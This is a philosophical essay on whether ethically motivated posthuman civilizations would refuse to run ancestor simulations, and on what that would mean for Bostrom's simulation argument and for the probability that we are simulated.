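# Would ethical posthumans refuse to run ancestor simulations?

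## The simulation argument and the case for refusal

A civilization far more advanced than ours might be able to run computer simulations of its own past, with conscious people inside them. On one view, it would refuse to run them because the people inside would suffer as we do. Whether that view is right affects how likely it is that we are living in such a simulation.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) argued in *Are you living in a computer simulation?* that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilizations at our level become posthuman, almost no posthuman civilizations run ancestor simulations in significant numbers, or we are almost certainly in a simulation. A posthuman civilization here is one that has acquired most of the technology that physical law allows, including vast computing power. An ancestor simulation is a computer simulation of the mental history of a civilization's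 ancestors, or of people like them, detailed enough that the simulated people are conscious. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Précis of Reality+*, a summary of his 2022 book, calls simulated beings sims and unsimulated ones nonsims.

The argument assumes substrate-independence, the view in philosophy of mind that a mind does not have to run on biological neurons and that a computer carrying out the right processes would also be conscious. Bostrom needs only a modest version of this view, in which copying the computational structure of a human brain in fine detail, say down to single synapses, would produce experience. He does not need every program that behaves like a person to be conscious.

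Peter Godfrey-Smith (2023), a philosopher, doubts that experience like ours could exist in a variety of non-biological forms. Chalmers (2024), in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, replies that the parts of a computer really do act on one another, so a simulated brain can have the same pattern of activity as the original and not merely describe it. The dispute is unsettled, but anyone who expects posthumans to refuse out of compassion has to assume, as Bostrom does, that sims could have experiences, because if they felt nothing there would be no suffering to object to.

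### Counting the simulated

By Bostrom's estimates, posthumans could have ample computing power for ancestor simulations. Estimates of the brain's processing run from about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. Bostrom multiplies this by 100 billion people, 50 years of life each and 30 million seconds a year, and estimates that simulating every human mind in history would take 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations. (The product is actually about ten times that, but the conclusion holds even if the estimate is off by several orders of magnitude.) A computer with the mass of a large planet, built on principles engineers already understand, might perform 10⁴² operations per second. On his figures, it could simulate the whole mental history of humankind using less than a millionth of its power for one second, and a civilization might build many such computers.

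Simulating the physical environment takes little computation compared with simulating the minds in it. A simulator only has to keep the inhabitants from noticing anything odd, so it can leave out the fine structure of the Earth's interior and generate the view through a microscope only when somebody looks.

Now count people. Take all the civilizations that reach roughly our level, and let H be the average number of people who live in one before it becomes posthuman. Let f_P be the fraction that do become posthuman, and N the average number of ancestor simulations that a posthuman civilization runs. Each simulation replays the whole earlier history, so it contains about H people. For every civilization at our level there are then, on average, H nonsims and f_P × N × H sims. The fraction of observers with human-type experiences who are sims is

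f_sim = f_P N H / (f_P N H + H)

and H cancels. N lumps together civilizations that want simulations and civilizations that do not, so Bostrom splits it. Let f_I be the share of posthuman civilizations that want to run ancestor simulations, counting any in which at least some individuals have both the interest and the means. Let N_I be the average number that each such interested civilization runs. Then N = f_I N_I, and

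f_sim = f_P f_I N_I / (f_P f_I N_I + 1)

Everything turns on the size of N_I. Suppose that one civilization in ten becomes posthuman, that one in ten of those is interested, and that each interested one runs a million simulations. The product f_P f_I N_I is 10,000, and f_sim is 10,000/10,001, or 99.99 per cent. The computing estimates would allow far more than a million. With N_I that large, the product can stay small only if f_P or f_I is tiny enough to cancel it, which leaves three possibilities, at least one of which must hold:

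- f_P is near 0, so almost no civilization at our level becomes posthuman;
- f_I is near 0, so almost no posthuman civilization runs a significant number of ancestor simulations (the second disjunct);
- f_sim is near 1, so almost everyone with experiences like ours is a sim.

### From a fraction to a belief about oneself

f_sim describes a population. To get from there to a belief about oneself, Bostrom uses what he calls a bland indifference principle. If you know that a fraction x of all observers with human-type experiences are sims, and you have no information suggesting that your own experiences are more or less likely than theirs to be simulated, your confidence that you are a sim should be x. His analogy is a stretch of DNA with no visible effects. If 30 per cent of people carry it and you have never had your genome read, you should be 30 per cent confident that you carry it. It makes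 no difference that the carriers all lead different lives.

The philosopher Brian Weatherson has questioned principles of this kind. One worry is that evidence may include more than experience, so that a person who really sees a table has the table itself as evidence, which a sim with the same experience lacks. Chalmers replies in *Online Appendices for Reality+* that if nine in ten zoo zebras are perfect holograms, a visitor standing in front of a real one should still be 90 per cent confident that it is a hologram. That seems right, and the simulation argument depends on little more than this.

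A harder problem is that nobody knows what f_sim is. Teruji Thomas (2021), in *Simulation Expectation*, avoids this problem by using an expected ratio. In his toy example, a person supposes for the moment that she is a nonsim and, on that supposition, gives a 0.9 chance to there being no sims like her and a 0.1 chance to there being 100 of them for every nonsim. The expected ratio is 10, and Thomas proves that, if she has no other relevant evidence, she should favour being a sim by at least 10 to 1. If this result applies to us, then believing that posthumans would probably refuse gives us little reason to think we are not sims. Applying it to us is the weak step, because it requires a class of people like us that is broad enough to include a great many sims but narrow enough that nothing else we know is relevant to whether we are sims. Thomas concedes that these two requirements are in tension.

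### The objection, premise by premise

The refusal objection is an argument that f_I is tiny. Written out, it goes like this:

1. The people in an ancestor simulation would suffer as we do.
2. Creating them is therefore wrong (the moral premise).
3. Almost all posthuman civilizations would come to accept that it is wrong (the convergence premise).
4. In those civilizations almost nobody would run the simulations anyway, either because nobody wanted to or because others prevented it (the enforcement premise).
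5. So f_I is near 0.

Bostrom himself speculates in the 2003 paper that advanced civilizations might all come to recognise "an ethical prohibition against running ancestor-simulations" because of the suffering in them. The passage was already in his 2001 draft, *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?*, and *Why Make a Matrix?*, his 2005 essay for a general audience, again lists ethical norms among the things that might stop a mature civilization from running such simulations.

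Nick Bostrom was not persuaded that ethical posthumans would refuse to run ancestor simulations. In "Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?", he writes that it is not clear that creating a human race is immoral, since we tend to place great value on the existence of our own. Even if advanced civilizations agreed that it was immoral, they would also need a social structure that could enforce a ban. He argues that the second disjunct, that posthuman civilizations almost never run ancestor simulations, requires these civilizations to converge on the same behaviour, whatever their reason for refraining.

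*The Ethics of a Simulated Universe*, a 2013 essay, defends the objection against these replies. It starts from the premise that a civilization able to simulate conscious people would almost certainly have escaped pain and death, so running an ancestor simulation would bring both back.

Morality is only one possible reason for f_I to be near 0. Posthumans might also stop wanting ancestor simulations. Bostrom suggests that they might have nothing left to learn from them, and that as entertainment the simulations would compete with direct stimulation of the brain's reward centres, a much more efficient source of pleasure. Bostrom (2009) even words the second disjunct as a convergence in which almost all mature civilizations "lose interest". If that happens, the objection's conclusion is right, but not because of its moral premise.

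A ban also raises a small problem of classification. f_I is the fraction of posthuman civilizations containing individuals with the interest and the means to run ancestor simulations, and a person can have both and still face a law that stops them. Read strictly, an effective ban lowers N_I and leaves f_I unchanged. Bostrom nevertheless places reliably enforced laws under the second disjunct. The choice doesn't affect f_sim, because f_I and N_I enter its formula only as a product.

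### Why the three-way choice survives

If the objection succeeds completely, then f_I is near 0, which is the second of Bostrom's three options. The objection therefore counts against the belief that we are sims, but it is consistent with his claim that one of the three options must be true.

People easily confuse the simulation argument with the hypothesis that we are in a simulation, but one can accept the argument and reject the hypothesis, as Bostrom (2025) explains in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*. For instance, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) published an essay called *Abolition and the Simulation Argument* about the philosopher David Pearce, who holds that we have a strong ethical duty to abolish suffering in all sentient life. The essay treats his philosophy as a further possibility that makes Bostrom's argument "a bit less impenetrable". But Bostrom's list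 of possibilities already includes a universe full of civilizations that think like Pearce and so run no ancestor simulations. The probabilities of the argument's three options trade off against each other, so a good case for refusal makes it less likely both that we are simulated and that civilizations go extinct early. If the case turns out to be bad, the probability goes back to those two options.

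Chalmers makes a similar reply to Godfrey-Smith, who thinks neither science nor recreation is a likely motive for running simulations. Chalmers thinks the scientific motive would be strong if simulating universes came to require few resources, but allows that ethics, resource demands or lack of interest might override it. Either way, he points out, anyone who doubts that simulators would have a motive is choosing one of the simulation argument's options.

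The three-way claim fails if all three options can be false together. *A Patch for the Simulation Argument* (Bostrom and Kulczycki 2011) shows how they can be. The original formula for the share of people who are sims goes wrong when civilizations differ greatly in population before the posthuman stage. In an example with two civilizations, one has a trillion members and dies out, while the other has a billion, becomes posthuman and runs 100 simulations of its history. The formula gives 50/51, or about 98 per cent, but there are 100 billion sims and 1,001 billion nonsims, so the true figure is about 9 per cent. All three options are false in this case, because half the civilizations became posthuman, every posthuman civilization ran simulations, and most people are still nonsims.

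Bostrom and Kulczycki offer two repairs. One is to assume that such populations do not differ by an astronomical factor. The argument would still work if they differed by a factor of a million, because a posthuman civilization could run so many simulations. The other is to count only people who live, as we do, near the start of the computer age, since their numbers should not vary as much. *Correcting Errors in the Bostrom/Kulczycki Simulation Arguments* reports serious mistakes in both repairs and fixes them, but finds the corrected arguments much less impressive than they first appeared. The trilemma therefore still raises technical questions about how to count people, which posthumans' ethical objections to running simulations would not settle.

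### Chalmers's sim blockers

Chalmers prefers a broader conclusion. He uses "sim blocker" for anything that prevents humanlike sims from greatly outnumbering humanlike nonsims, a humanlike being having roughly the sorts of conscious experience that we have. If there are no sim blockers, he argues, most humanlike beings are sims, and if most humanlike beings are sims, we probably are too. So either there are sim blockers or we are probably sims. He names six:

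- nonsims will die before creating sims;
- nonsims will choose not to create sims;
- intelligent sims are impossible;
- conscious sims are impossible;
- simulators will avoid creating conscious sims;
- sims will require too much computer power.

Bostrom lists extinction and not running simulations as options, but he assumes that consciousness is substrate-independent and that posthumans would have enough computing power. Chalmers finds this division fairly arbitrary, and he seems right, since substrate-independence is hardly more obvious than the survival of civilizations. His appendices add two more reasons that sims might not outnumber nonsims. Posthumans might populate the unsimulated world with so many robots or biological humans with experiences like ours that nonsims stay in the majority. Or we might be the only humanlike nonsims in the galaxy, in which case one civilization's failure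 to create sims would be enough to prevent a sim majority.

He also corrects the logic of Bostrom's conclusion, which has the form "either there is a blocker, or we should be confident that we are sims". The premises imply only that we should be confident of the whole statement "either there is a blocker, or we are sims". Somebody who is unsure whether posthumans would refuse can therefore divide her confidence between refusal and being a sim without contradicting herself.

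Ethics could produce two of the six blockers. In one, nonsims choose not to create sims, so historians and artists who wanted simulations have to go without. In the other, simulators avoid creating *conscious* sims but can still run millions of simulations populated by unconscious figures. These figures are not observers, so they add nothing to f_sim. They would not be victims either, according to Chalmers, who holds that a philosophical zombie (a being that behaves like a person but has no conscious experience) lacks moral status, the standing of a being whose welfare must be taken into account for its own sake. *The Ethics of a Simulated Universe* gives the example of an enthusiast in the far future who wants to live through the American Civil War. The visitor may choose to be able to feel pain, but the simulated soldiers do not have to feel any, even during surgery.

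An ancestor simulation by definition contains conscious people, so both policies fall under the second disjunct. Avoiding conscious sims is the smaller sacrifice, and so perhaps the easier one to expect of people who still want simulations. But it requires a way to produce convincing human behaviour without experience, and Bostrom remarks that it is not obvious this is possible. He assumes that a synapse-by-synapse copy of a brain would be conscious, so careful simulators would have to build their characters more crudely. In the FAQ he mentions one such method, which uses stored statistical patterns for the extras and simulates only a few key people in full. A simulated history with no conscious people would have to use cruder methods like this for everyone, including characters who talk to one another for whole lifetimes, and nobody knows whether that would work.

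## Would it be wrong to run an ancestor simulation?

Suffering in a simulation can make running it wrong only if the people who suffer matter morally. In chapter 18 of *Reality+*, David Chalmers considers an intelligence agency that builds simulated humans with complete simulated brains and tortures them to learn how people react to torture. Chalmers thinks this is horrific if the simulated humans are conscious and suffer, but perhaps acceptable if they feel nothing, because in his view consciousness gives a being moral status.

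Chalmers tests this with a variant of the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is about to kill one conscious human, and the driver can switch it to a track where it will kill five philosophical zombies. When Chalmers polls people, most say the driver should switch, which suggests at least that consciousness is relevant to moral status. It is harder to show that a being without consciousness has no moral status at all. If the choice is between one conscious chicken and a planet of humanlike zombies, some people save the zombies, and Chalmers admits that his own intuition wavers. In the Future of Life Institute interview *David Chalmers on Reality+* (2022), he allows that intelligence, planning or reasoning might carry some moral weight without consciousness. This doubt matters little here, because the people in an ancestor simulation are conscious by definition.

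The philosopher Peter Singer, like Jeremy Bentham in the eighteenth century, holds that a being counts morally only if it can suffer or enjoy things. Chalmers replies by imagining "philosophical Vulcans", a more extreme version of Mr Spock's species in *Star Trek*. They are conscious, think and pursue goals such as advancing science, but they never have good or bad feelings such as pleasure or pain. Chalmers says it would be monstrous to kill a Vulcan to save an hour on the way to work, even one who didn't care whether it went on living. Readers may be less sure about killing a Vulcan who didn't care. Singer and Chalmers would agree that simulated humans count, since they can suffer. But if Chalmers is right, conscious life has some value apart from its pleasures and pains, so the total pain in a simulated history would not be enough to show that running it was wrong.

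Chalmers also argues that a perfect simulation of a human brain would have the same sort of consciousness as the original. Sims would then have the same moral status as ordinary humans, and it would be wrong to kill five of them to save one nonsim. If this sounds like letting a human die for the sake of some computer processes, Chalmers suggests imagining that we are the sims and asking whether our simulators may kill five of us to save one of themselves. He gives the same reply to the idea that sims count for less because they are not in the top-level universe.

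### Parents and simulators

None of this shows that it is wrong to create sims. Human babies have full moral status, and most people think it is permissible to have children, even though every child will suffer and eventually die.

Chalmers draws the same parallel later in the chapter, according to Shortform's *PDF Summary* of the book. He thinks that creating conscious beings can be acceptable, or even good, if they are likely to live good lives, and that the same goes for sims. He finds it too strong to say, as some philosophers do, that creating people is always wrong because they are bound to suffer. But he suggests that simulating a war just to predict its outcome could be indefensible because of what it would do to the people inside.

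The best-known argument for the view that Chalmers rejects comes from the philosopher David Benatar, who holds that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. People who never exist therefore avoid pain and miss nothing. If Benatar is right, the moral premise is true, but anyone who uses his argument against ancestor simulations must also oppose having children.

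Bostrom relies on the more common attitude when he replies that creating a human race may not be immoral, given how much we value our own. But that attitude supports his reply less than it might seem to, because people can be glad that humanity exists without thinking that somebody should make another one. Similarly, a man can be glad to be alive and still think that his mother was too young to have him.

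Simulators also have far more control than parents do. In *Let's Hope We're Not Living in a Simulation*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2024) argues that if we have simulators, they owe us benevolence, because they are responsible for our existence and for how happy or miserable we are. Beings who could create our world could probably also adjust it. For instance, they could have given Hitler a heart attack without anyone thinking it a miracle. Schwitzgebel concludes that our simulators would be cruel or at best grossly irresponsible, and that this would make the world's evils worse, just as it is worse for a child to die of neglect than in an unforeseeable accident. *The Ethics of a Simulated Universe* borrows a similar comparison from the seventeenth-century philosopher Pierre Bayle, in which a creator who gives people free will, knowing how terribly they will use it, is like a parent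 who allows a child a freedom, knowing it will kill the child.

*Theodicy and the simulation hypothesis* raises the question of whether simulators owe us anything more than a life with more good in it than bad. That standard seems too low. Parents who withheld a cheap painkiller from a child in agony could not justify it by saying that the child's life was good on the whole.

The comparison with parents supports creating sims and then looking after them. But in a faithful replay of history, the simulators can do very little to look after them, because if they stopped the massacres, the simulation would no longer be a replay.

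Posthumans might claim that the knowledge gained justifies running an ancestor simulation. *The Ethics of a Simulated Universe* compares such simulations with animal experiments, which in the United States need approval from a committee. The research must be able to produce new information, teach something that no alternative could, yield important knowledge, and treat the animals humanely. According to the essay, an ancestor simulation would probably meet only the first condition.

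The argument may overestimate how important the knowledge would be to posthumans. In *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*, Bradford Saad (2023) imagines researchers simulating many variations of the twenty-first century to see how often nuclear war breaks out. The findings would be important to anyone living in that century. Posthumans would have less use for them, having already survived their own version of it, though the findings might tell them something about other civilizations. In any case, the simulated victims of those nuclear wars would not be treated humanely.

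### Pearce's case against replaying history

David Pearce gives three arguments in HedWeb's *Objections*, a series of replies to critics of his plan to abolish suffering. He first argues that running an ancestor simulation means re-creating Auschwitz, slavery, torture and child abuse, with victims who feel it, even though the phrase sounds like research. He says that if a sociopath planned a terrorist attack and called it an ancestor simulation, we would lock him up, not give him a research grant. He adds that because the simulations would take so few resources, simulators might repeat the worst acts in history an untold number of times. That same abundance of copies makes it seem likely that we are sims.

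If sims are conscious, Pearce's description is accurate but selective. The same program would also re-create every friendship and happy childhood in history. Having a baby can likewise be accurately described as creating somebody who will grieve, fall ill and die. The description shows that a replay would involve terrible suffering, but leaves open whether anything could justify it. Repetition doesn't settle the question either, because a million runs multiply the good by a million along with the bad. Pearce's point is stronger when it concerns what simulators would know. Parents take a small risk that their child will come to a dreadful end, while anyone who replays the twentieth century knows that millions of people will.

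Pearce calls this line of thought "long on rhetorical questions and short on definitive proof". He then considers a reply close to Bostrom's. Most people value life despite its miseries, so simulators who think as we do might judge our history worth simulating despite the miseries in it. Pearce answers that computing power is finite, and a computer that runs our history could be running a paradise instead. He asks why simulators wouldn't create as many of the best possible worlds as the machine can hold. The difference could be very large. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* points out that humans can only live so long and feel so much joy, and that conscious machines might not have these limits.

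This argument works even if our lives are well worth living. It would count just as much against a simulated history with only minor suffering, if the computer could have run something better. But the argument succeeds only if we must always do the best we can, and most people don't believe that. Suppose a couple have a child now, although a child born five years later would have had an easier life. Most people would say they have done nothing wrong. Their child has no obvious complaint either, because if they had waited, somebody else would have been born. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem, and it arises for sims too, because if the simulators had run a paradise, other people would have lived in it.

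Pearce could reply that the couple had reasons for not waiting, whereas simulators can run a paradise on the same machine with the same resources. It does seem wrong to save only one person if you can save two just as easily. But the two options are not equally good for simulators who want to learn about the past, because a paradise would not teach them about it.

They also don't have to choose between paradises and histories. On Bostrom's figures, a planet-sized computer could devote 99.9999 per cent of its power to paradises and still run a million human histories on the rest in about twelve days. Someone who thinks we must always do the best we can would want the rest used for paradises as well. For everyone else, opportunity cost is only a weak reason to run no histories, even though it is a good reason to run many paradises.

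Pearce also distrusts our judgement that lives like ours are worth creating. He attributes it partly to status quo bias, a preference for things as they are, which he thinks is to some extent inherited. He points out that when we are asked directly, we do not want more of the world's worst scourges. We care for terminally ill children but don't try to create more of them, and nobody would choose to re-create their last toothache.

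A bias in favour of our own lives weakens Bostrom's reply, which depends on how we tend to see our own existence. The people giving the opinion are also an unrepresentative sample. Most of the 100 billion humans in Bostrom's count lived before anaesthetics, and nobody can ask the children who died in famines whether their lives were worth it. The bias makes our favourable view weaker evidence that our lives are worth creating, but it doesn't show that they aren't. A tendency to gloom is partly inherited too, so unfavourable views may also be biased.

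Pearce's examples also provide little evidence about whole lives. Someone who would refuse a toothache on its own might happily accept a seventy-year life that included several. And people who want children try to avoid having a terminally ill child partly because they hope to have a healthy one instead, which brings back the argument from opportunity cost.

### A worked example

Suppose a simulated history contains 100 people. Ninety-eight of them have lives worth living, scored at +10 each. The other two have dreadful lives, scored at −70 each. One might be a slave whose owner works him to death, and the other a child who dies slowly and in pain. At the same rate, Bostrom's 100 billion people would include two billion with dreadful lives.

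If we simply add up welfare, the total is 980 − 140 = 840, which is better than creating nobody. Running the simulation would still be wrong if we must always produce the highest total and the same computer could instead run 100 lives at +50 each, for a total of 5,000.

Now suppose we give suffering priority by multiplying the scores of the dreadful lives by some weight. With a weight of 5, the total is 980 − 700 = 280, and the simulation is still worth running. With a weight of 10, it is 980 − 1,400 = −420, and the simulation is not worth running. The verdict changes at a weight of 7, and there is no agreed way to choose the weight. Some people would reject this history however well the other 98 lives went, because they think no number of good lives can make up for a dreadful one. But it is hard to see how they could approve of human reproduction as a whole, since some of the children born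 next year will certainly have dreadful lives.

Others think it is wrong to use people without their consent, however much good it does overall. A surgeon may not kill a healthy patient to save several others with the organs, and in the same way, the 98 good lives would not justify the two dreadful ones. Sims cannot consent to being created, but neither can babies, so the objection has to be mainly about using them. In Saad's example, people die in simulated nuclear wars so that researchers can estimate a probability, and rescuing them would spoil the result. Most of the 98 might later be glad they were created, which could perhaps stand in for consent, but the other two are unlikely to be glad.

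This seems the best case for the moral premise, because it explains how having a child can be permissible while replaying a genocide for research is wrong. It would apply equally to simulations run for entertainment, but it is weaker against simulators who create people for those people's own sake.

### Bringing back the dead

A simulation might benefit the people it simulates. A reader commenting on *The Ethics of a Simulated Universe* suggested that a simulation could preserve the experiences of those who die in it, so that in a sense they would not be dead. By extension, one might say that simulating our real ancestors brings them back.

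A replay alone would do little for them. A slave would go through the same enslavement and death again. To benefit him, the simulators would have to let him go on living afterwards. Bostrom notes that an afterlife would be a real possibility for sims, and it could change the sums in the example. If the two victims each had an afterlife worth +100, each of their lives would be worth +30 and the total would be 1,040. There would then be no dreadful lives to give extra weight to, although someone who weighs episodes of suffering rather than whole lives would still object.

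It is also doubtful that the sim would be the person who died. Chalmers told the Future of Life Institute's interviewer that if he were uploading himself to a computer, he would prefer to replace his neurons gradually, perhaps ten at a time, as the safest way to survive the change. Simulators could not do this for someone who died centuries ago. Nearly everyone in history also left no record of their brain, so the simulators would have to guess at most of it. They would probably create a new person who resembled the dead one, and they would need the same justification for doing so as for creating anyone else.

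If posthumans somehow had a complete record of a person's brain at the moment of death, they could start the simulation from there. They would need to replay the life only if they couldn't reconstruct the person's mind any other way, and even then they would have to know enough about the life to be sure they were replaying the right one.

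## Would almost every civilization refuse?

Even if running ancestor simulations is wrong, refusal keeps f_sim low only if almost every posthuman civilization refuses. Suppose again that one civilization in ten becomes posthuman (f_P = 0.1) and that each interested one runs a million simulations (N_I = 1,000,000). These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. If every posthuman civilization were interested, there would be 100,000 sims for every nonsim. The table shows how this ratio falls as more of them refuse.

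| Posthuman civilizations that run simulations | Sims for every nonsim | f_sim |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100,000 | 99.999% |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 99% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.01 | 1% |

So if 99.9 per cent of posthuman civilizations refused, about 99 per cent of people with experiences like ours would still be sims. That share would fall to 50 per cent only if all but one in 100,000 civilizations refused, and to 1 per cent only if all but about one in ten million did.

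Bostrom points out that the more simulations the interested civilizations run, the rarer those civilizations must be, and a million simulations each may be far too low an estimate. On his figures, a planet-sized computer could run a million human histories in a second, or about 30 trillion in a year. If each interested civilization ran one such computer for a year, keeping f_sim at 50 per cent would require all but one in three trillion to refuse. Chalmers, however, expects many simulations to cover less than a whole history. If the average simulation contained only a hundredth as many people as a whole history, one civilization in a thousand could run a million of them and sims would still be only half of all people.

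Rationing would also lower f_sim. If every posthuman civilization ran only ten simulations, there would be one sim for every nonsim, and f_sim would be 50 per cent. So posthumans wouldn't have to think every ancestor simulation was wrong, and might allow a few for important research, much as an ethics committee allows some animal experiments. But a limit, like a ban, would work only if almost every civilization kept to it. If one in a thousand ignored it and ran a million simulations, f_sim would go back up to 99 per cent.

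### Agreement and enforcement

Bostrom requires both moral agreement and a social structure that can enforce a ban, because a civilization counts toward f_I if even a few of its members have the desire and the means to run simulations. A society where nearly everyone condemns simulations still counts if nobody can stop one wealthy dissenter from running them.

Almost every human society forbids murder, and people still commit it. A ban on ancestor simulations would have to work much better than that, because a single offender could run a million histories with one second's access to a planet-sized computer. In a civilization of a trillion people, if only one in a billion wanted to run simulations, the ban would have to stop a thousand people.

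The dissenters wouldn't have to be cruel. Someone who gave suffering only a little extra weight might believe that a history with 98 good lives for every two dreadful ones was worth creating. Someone else might want to bring back the dead.

A ban would be easier to enforce if very large computers were scarce, or if the authorities could see what each one was running. Governments have kept nuclear weapons out of private hands since 1945, largely because the material for a bomb is hard to make. Computing power would probably be harder to control, since posthumans would use it for almost everything.

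In Bostrom's other route to the second disjunct, which doesn't depend on enforcement, almost all individual posthumans lose the desire to run ancestor simulations. He thinks this would take a significant change in motivation, because many humans would certainly run them if they could afford to. He concludes that if the second disjunct is true by either route, posthuman societies will be very different from ours. They won't contain fairly wealthy, independent people who have the full range of human desires and are free to act on them.

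Almost universal refusal may be less surprising among beings who can redesign their own minds. A civilization that had got rid of cruelty might also make sure that nobody was born wanting to watch a massacre. But people could also want ancestor simulations out of curiosity or grief, and posthumans would have more reason to keep those motives. *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* argues that fear for their own survival might also stop them, but that is not a moral reason.

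### Does intelligence bring empathy?

On HedWeb, David Pearce argues that empathy will make posthumans converge on refusing to run ancestor simulations. He expects our descendants to become more intelligent by rewriting their own code, and he thinks greater intelligence includes a greater capacity to understand what it is like to be somebody else. He considers it a fault of IQ tests that they don't measure this capacity. In his view, a lack of empathy is an intellectual limitation as well as a moral one, because a person who can't tell what others are going through is missing something about the world. Pearce finds it inconceivable that posthumans with any inkling of what it is like to be burned alive as a witch, or to spend a whole life in a veal crate, would deliberately re-create such experiences.

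One advantage of this argument is that it doesn't depend on anything peculiar to humans. Civilizations that evolved on different planets might have very little in common, but if intelligence leads to empathy, it should do so on all of them.

But someone can understand suffering without caring about it. A skilled torturer knows what hurts. Pearce could reply that the torturer has only a crude idea of his victim's pain, and that nobody who fully grasped it could remain indifferent. That may be true, but people who have endured terrible pain sometimes inflict it on others. Posthumans who understood our misery perfectly would also understand our happiness, and they would need more than empathy to decide how to weigh one against the other.

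Pearce also means more by "posthuman" than Bostrom does. For Bostrom, a civilization is posthuman once it has the technology. Pearce also requires it to have overcome humanity's intellectual limitations, including its limited empathy. A ruthless civilization with planet-sized computers might not be posthuman in Pearce's sense, but it could still run ancestor simulations, and the people in them would count towards f_sim. Pearce therefore needs to show that civilizations don't acquire such computers without also acquiring greater empathy. He admits that universal posthuman benevolence is speculative and that history makes dystopias easier to imagine than a transition to paradise, though he also regards reflex cynicism as a pathology of our evolved minds.

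### If posthuman motives are unfathomable

Perhaps we can't predict what posthumans would want at all, an objection Pearce raises against his own argument. Posthumans' purposes may be as far beyond us as ours are beyond beetles, and they may run simulations for reasons we lack the concepts to express. If we are sims, they could even have designed the simulation to keep us ignorant of those reasons.

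He answers that this kind of ignorance gives us no reason to expect simulations either. The idea of running them appeals to some early twenty-first-century humans because it sounds like something more advanced versions of ourselves would enjoy. If posthuman motives are unfathomable, that reason disappears. And since posthumans could do an immense number of other things, the probability that they would choose this one might seem extremely small.

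Godfrey-Smith (2023) makes a similar complaint in *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy*. The simulation argument is supposed to start from our ordinary picture of the world, including our ideas about what intelligent agents tend to want, and show that this picture itself gives us reason to doubt our situation. He says the argument loses a lot whenever its defenders have to say "who knows why they'd do it?"

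This is a good answer to anyone confident that posthumans would run simulations, but it doesn't show that they would refuse. A civilization does an enormous number of things, and running an ancestor simulation might take it only a second. If we know nothing about posthuman motives, we also can't say that fewer than one civilization in 100,000 would have a motive for running simulations, and Pearce can't rely on posthuman empathy.

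### One civilization or many

In his interview with the Future of Life Institute, Chalmers said he was inclined to expect many sims if sims are possible, because only some civilizations would need to create them for there to be a great many. This reasoning is strongest if there are many civilizations. Suppose that each posthuman civilization has a 99 per cent chance of refusing, whatever the others do. The chance of no simulations is then 99 per cent if there is one civilization, about 37 per cent if there are a hundred, and about one in 23,000 if there are a thousand.

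Those figures apply only if the civilizations decide independently. If Pearce is right, the same growth in empathy would push all of them towards refusal, so their decisions wouldn't be independent. A common cause like this is the only realistic way for a thousand civilizations to make the same choice.

Chalmers finds "We are alone", the sim blocker on which we are the galaxy's only humanlike nonsims, more plausible in advance than blockers that require many populations to die out or refuse. If there is only one civilization, there doesn't need to be a common cause that leads many to the same outcome.

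But our descendants would still have to enforce a refusal among themselves. If they spread through the galaxy, some of their settlements would be tens of thousands of light years apart, and the ban would have to hold in every settlement for as long as it lasted. Whether there are people like us in other galaxies also matters, because their simulations would count towards f_sim too.

### From fractions to probabilities

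Being 90 per cent sure that almost every civilization refuses is different from thinking that 90 per cent of civilizations refuse. If 90 per cent refused, f_sim would still be 99.99 per cent on the illustrative figures. Somebody who is 90 per cent sure that almost every civilization refuses thinks there are probably hardly any sims.

In 2003, Bostrom thought it sensible, given how little we know, to divide one's confidence roughly evenly between his three options. That would mean about a one-third chance that almost no posthuman civilization runs ancestor simulations, whether for moral or other reasons, and about a one-third chance that we are living in a simulation.

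This even split doesn't follow from his bland indifference principle, because that principle is about which observer you are, not which theory of the world is true. The split also depends on how one lists the options. Dividing confidence evenly among Chalmers's six sim blockers and the hypothesis that we are sims would give that hypothesis only a one-in-seven chance.

*The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* reports that Bostrom put the probability of the simulation hypothesis at about 20 per cent in 2005. In his 2025 FAQ, he prefers not to give a number, partly because it might suggest false precision, and says only that the hypothesis has a "substantial probability". He notes that people who hear the argument often find one of its three options obviously true but disagree about which one, and he thinks many of them, if not all, are overconfident. This is a reasonable warning to people who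 feel sure that posthumans would refuse, because others feel equally sure that civilizations will die out first.

Chalmers multiplies two estimates. He gives at least a 50 per cent chance that conscious humanlike sims are possible, and at least a 50 per cent chance that, if they are, many of them will exist. If the two are roughly independent, the chance that we are sims is at least about 25 per cent. Moral refusal affects the second estimate. It is one reason why sims might be possible but rare, and Chalmers gives all such reasons together, including extinction, at most a 50 per cent chance. Someone who accepted the first estimate but thought there was only a 10 per cent chance of many sims would put the chance that we are sims at about 5 per cent.

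Godfrey-Smith thinks 25 per cent is much too high. He argues that researchers could simulate something very local in space and time instead of everything, and that simulating us for recreation would be rather sadistic. Chalmers replied in 2024 that scientists could simulate universes with different laws to understand the range of possible universes. He added that even Godfrey-Smith should accept a 10 per cent chance that conscious humanlike sims are possible and a 10 per cent chance that nonsims would create many of them. That would make it 1 per cent likely that most humanlike beings are sims, which Chalmers considers enough to take the hypothesis seriously.

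Godfrey-Smith (2024), in *Simulation Scenarios*, accepts the first 10 per cent but not the second. He thinks the chance that creating enough sims is feasible and that someone bothers to do it is below 1 per cent. That would put the probability that most humanlike beings are sims below 0.1 per cent. He adds that the harder the project is, the more committed the simulators would have to be, and that they would also need a peculiar kind of malice, since our world contains things like malaria.

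Chalmers's example of a scientific motive is not very convincing, because a physicist could learn a lot about possible laws of nature from universes without people. Historians would have a better reason to simulate people. But Godfrey-Smith's figure of less than 1 per cent has to cover everyone who will ever have the technology, and the lack of an obvious motive seems too weak a reason for such a low figure. People already spend fortunes on projects that almost everyone else finds pointless.

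### Ninety per cent sure of refusal

Suppose you are 90 per cent confident that refusal is so nearly universal that there are almost no sims. You also think that if you are wrong, there are 100 sims for every nonsim. How confident should you be that you are a sim?

There is a 10 per cent chance that sims exist, and if they do, 100 out of every 101 people are sims. By indifference alone, the probability that we are sims is therefore 0.1 × 100/101, or about 9.9 per cent.

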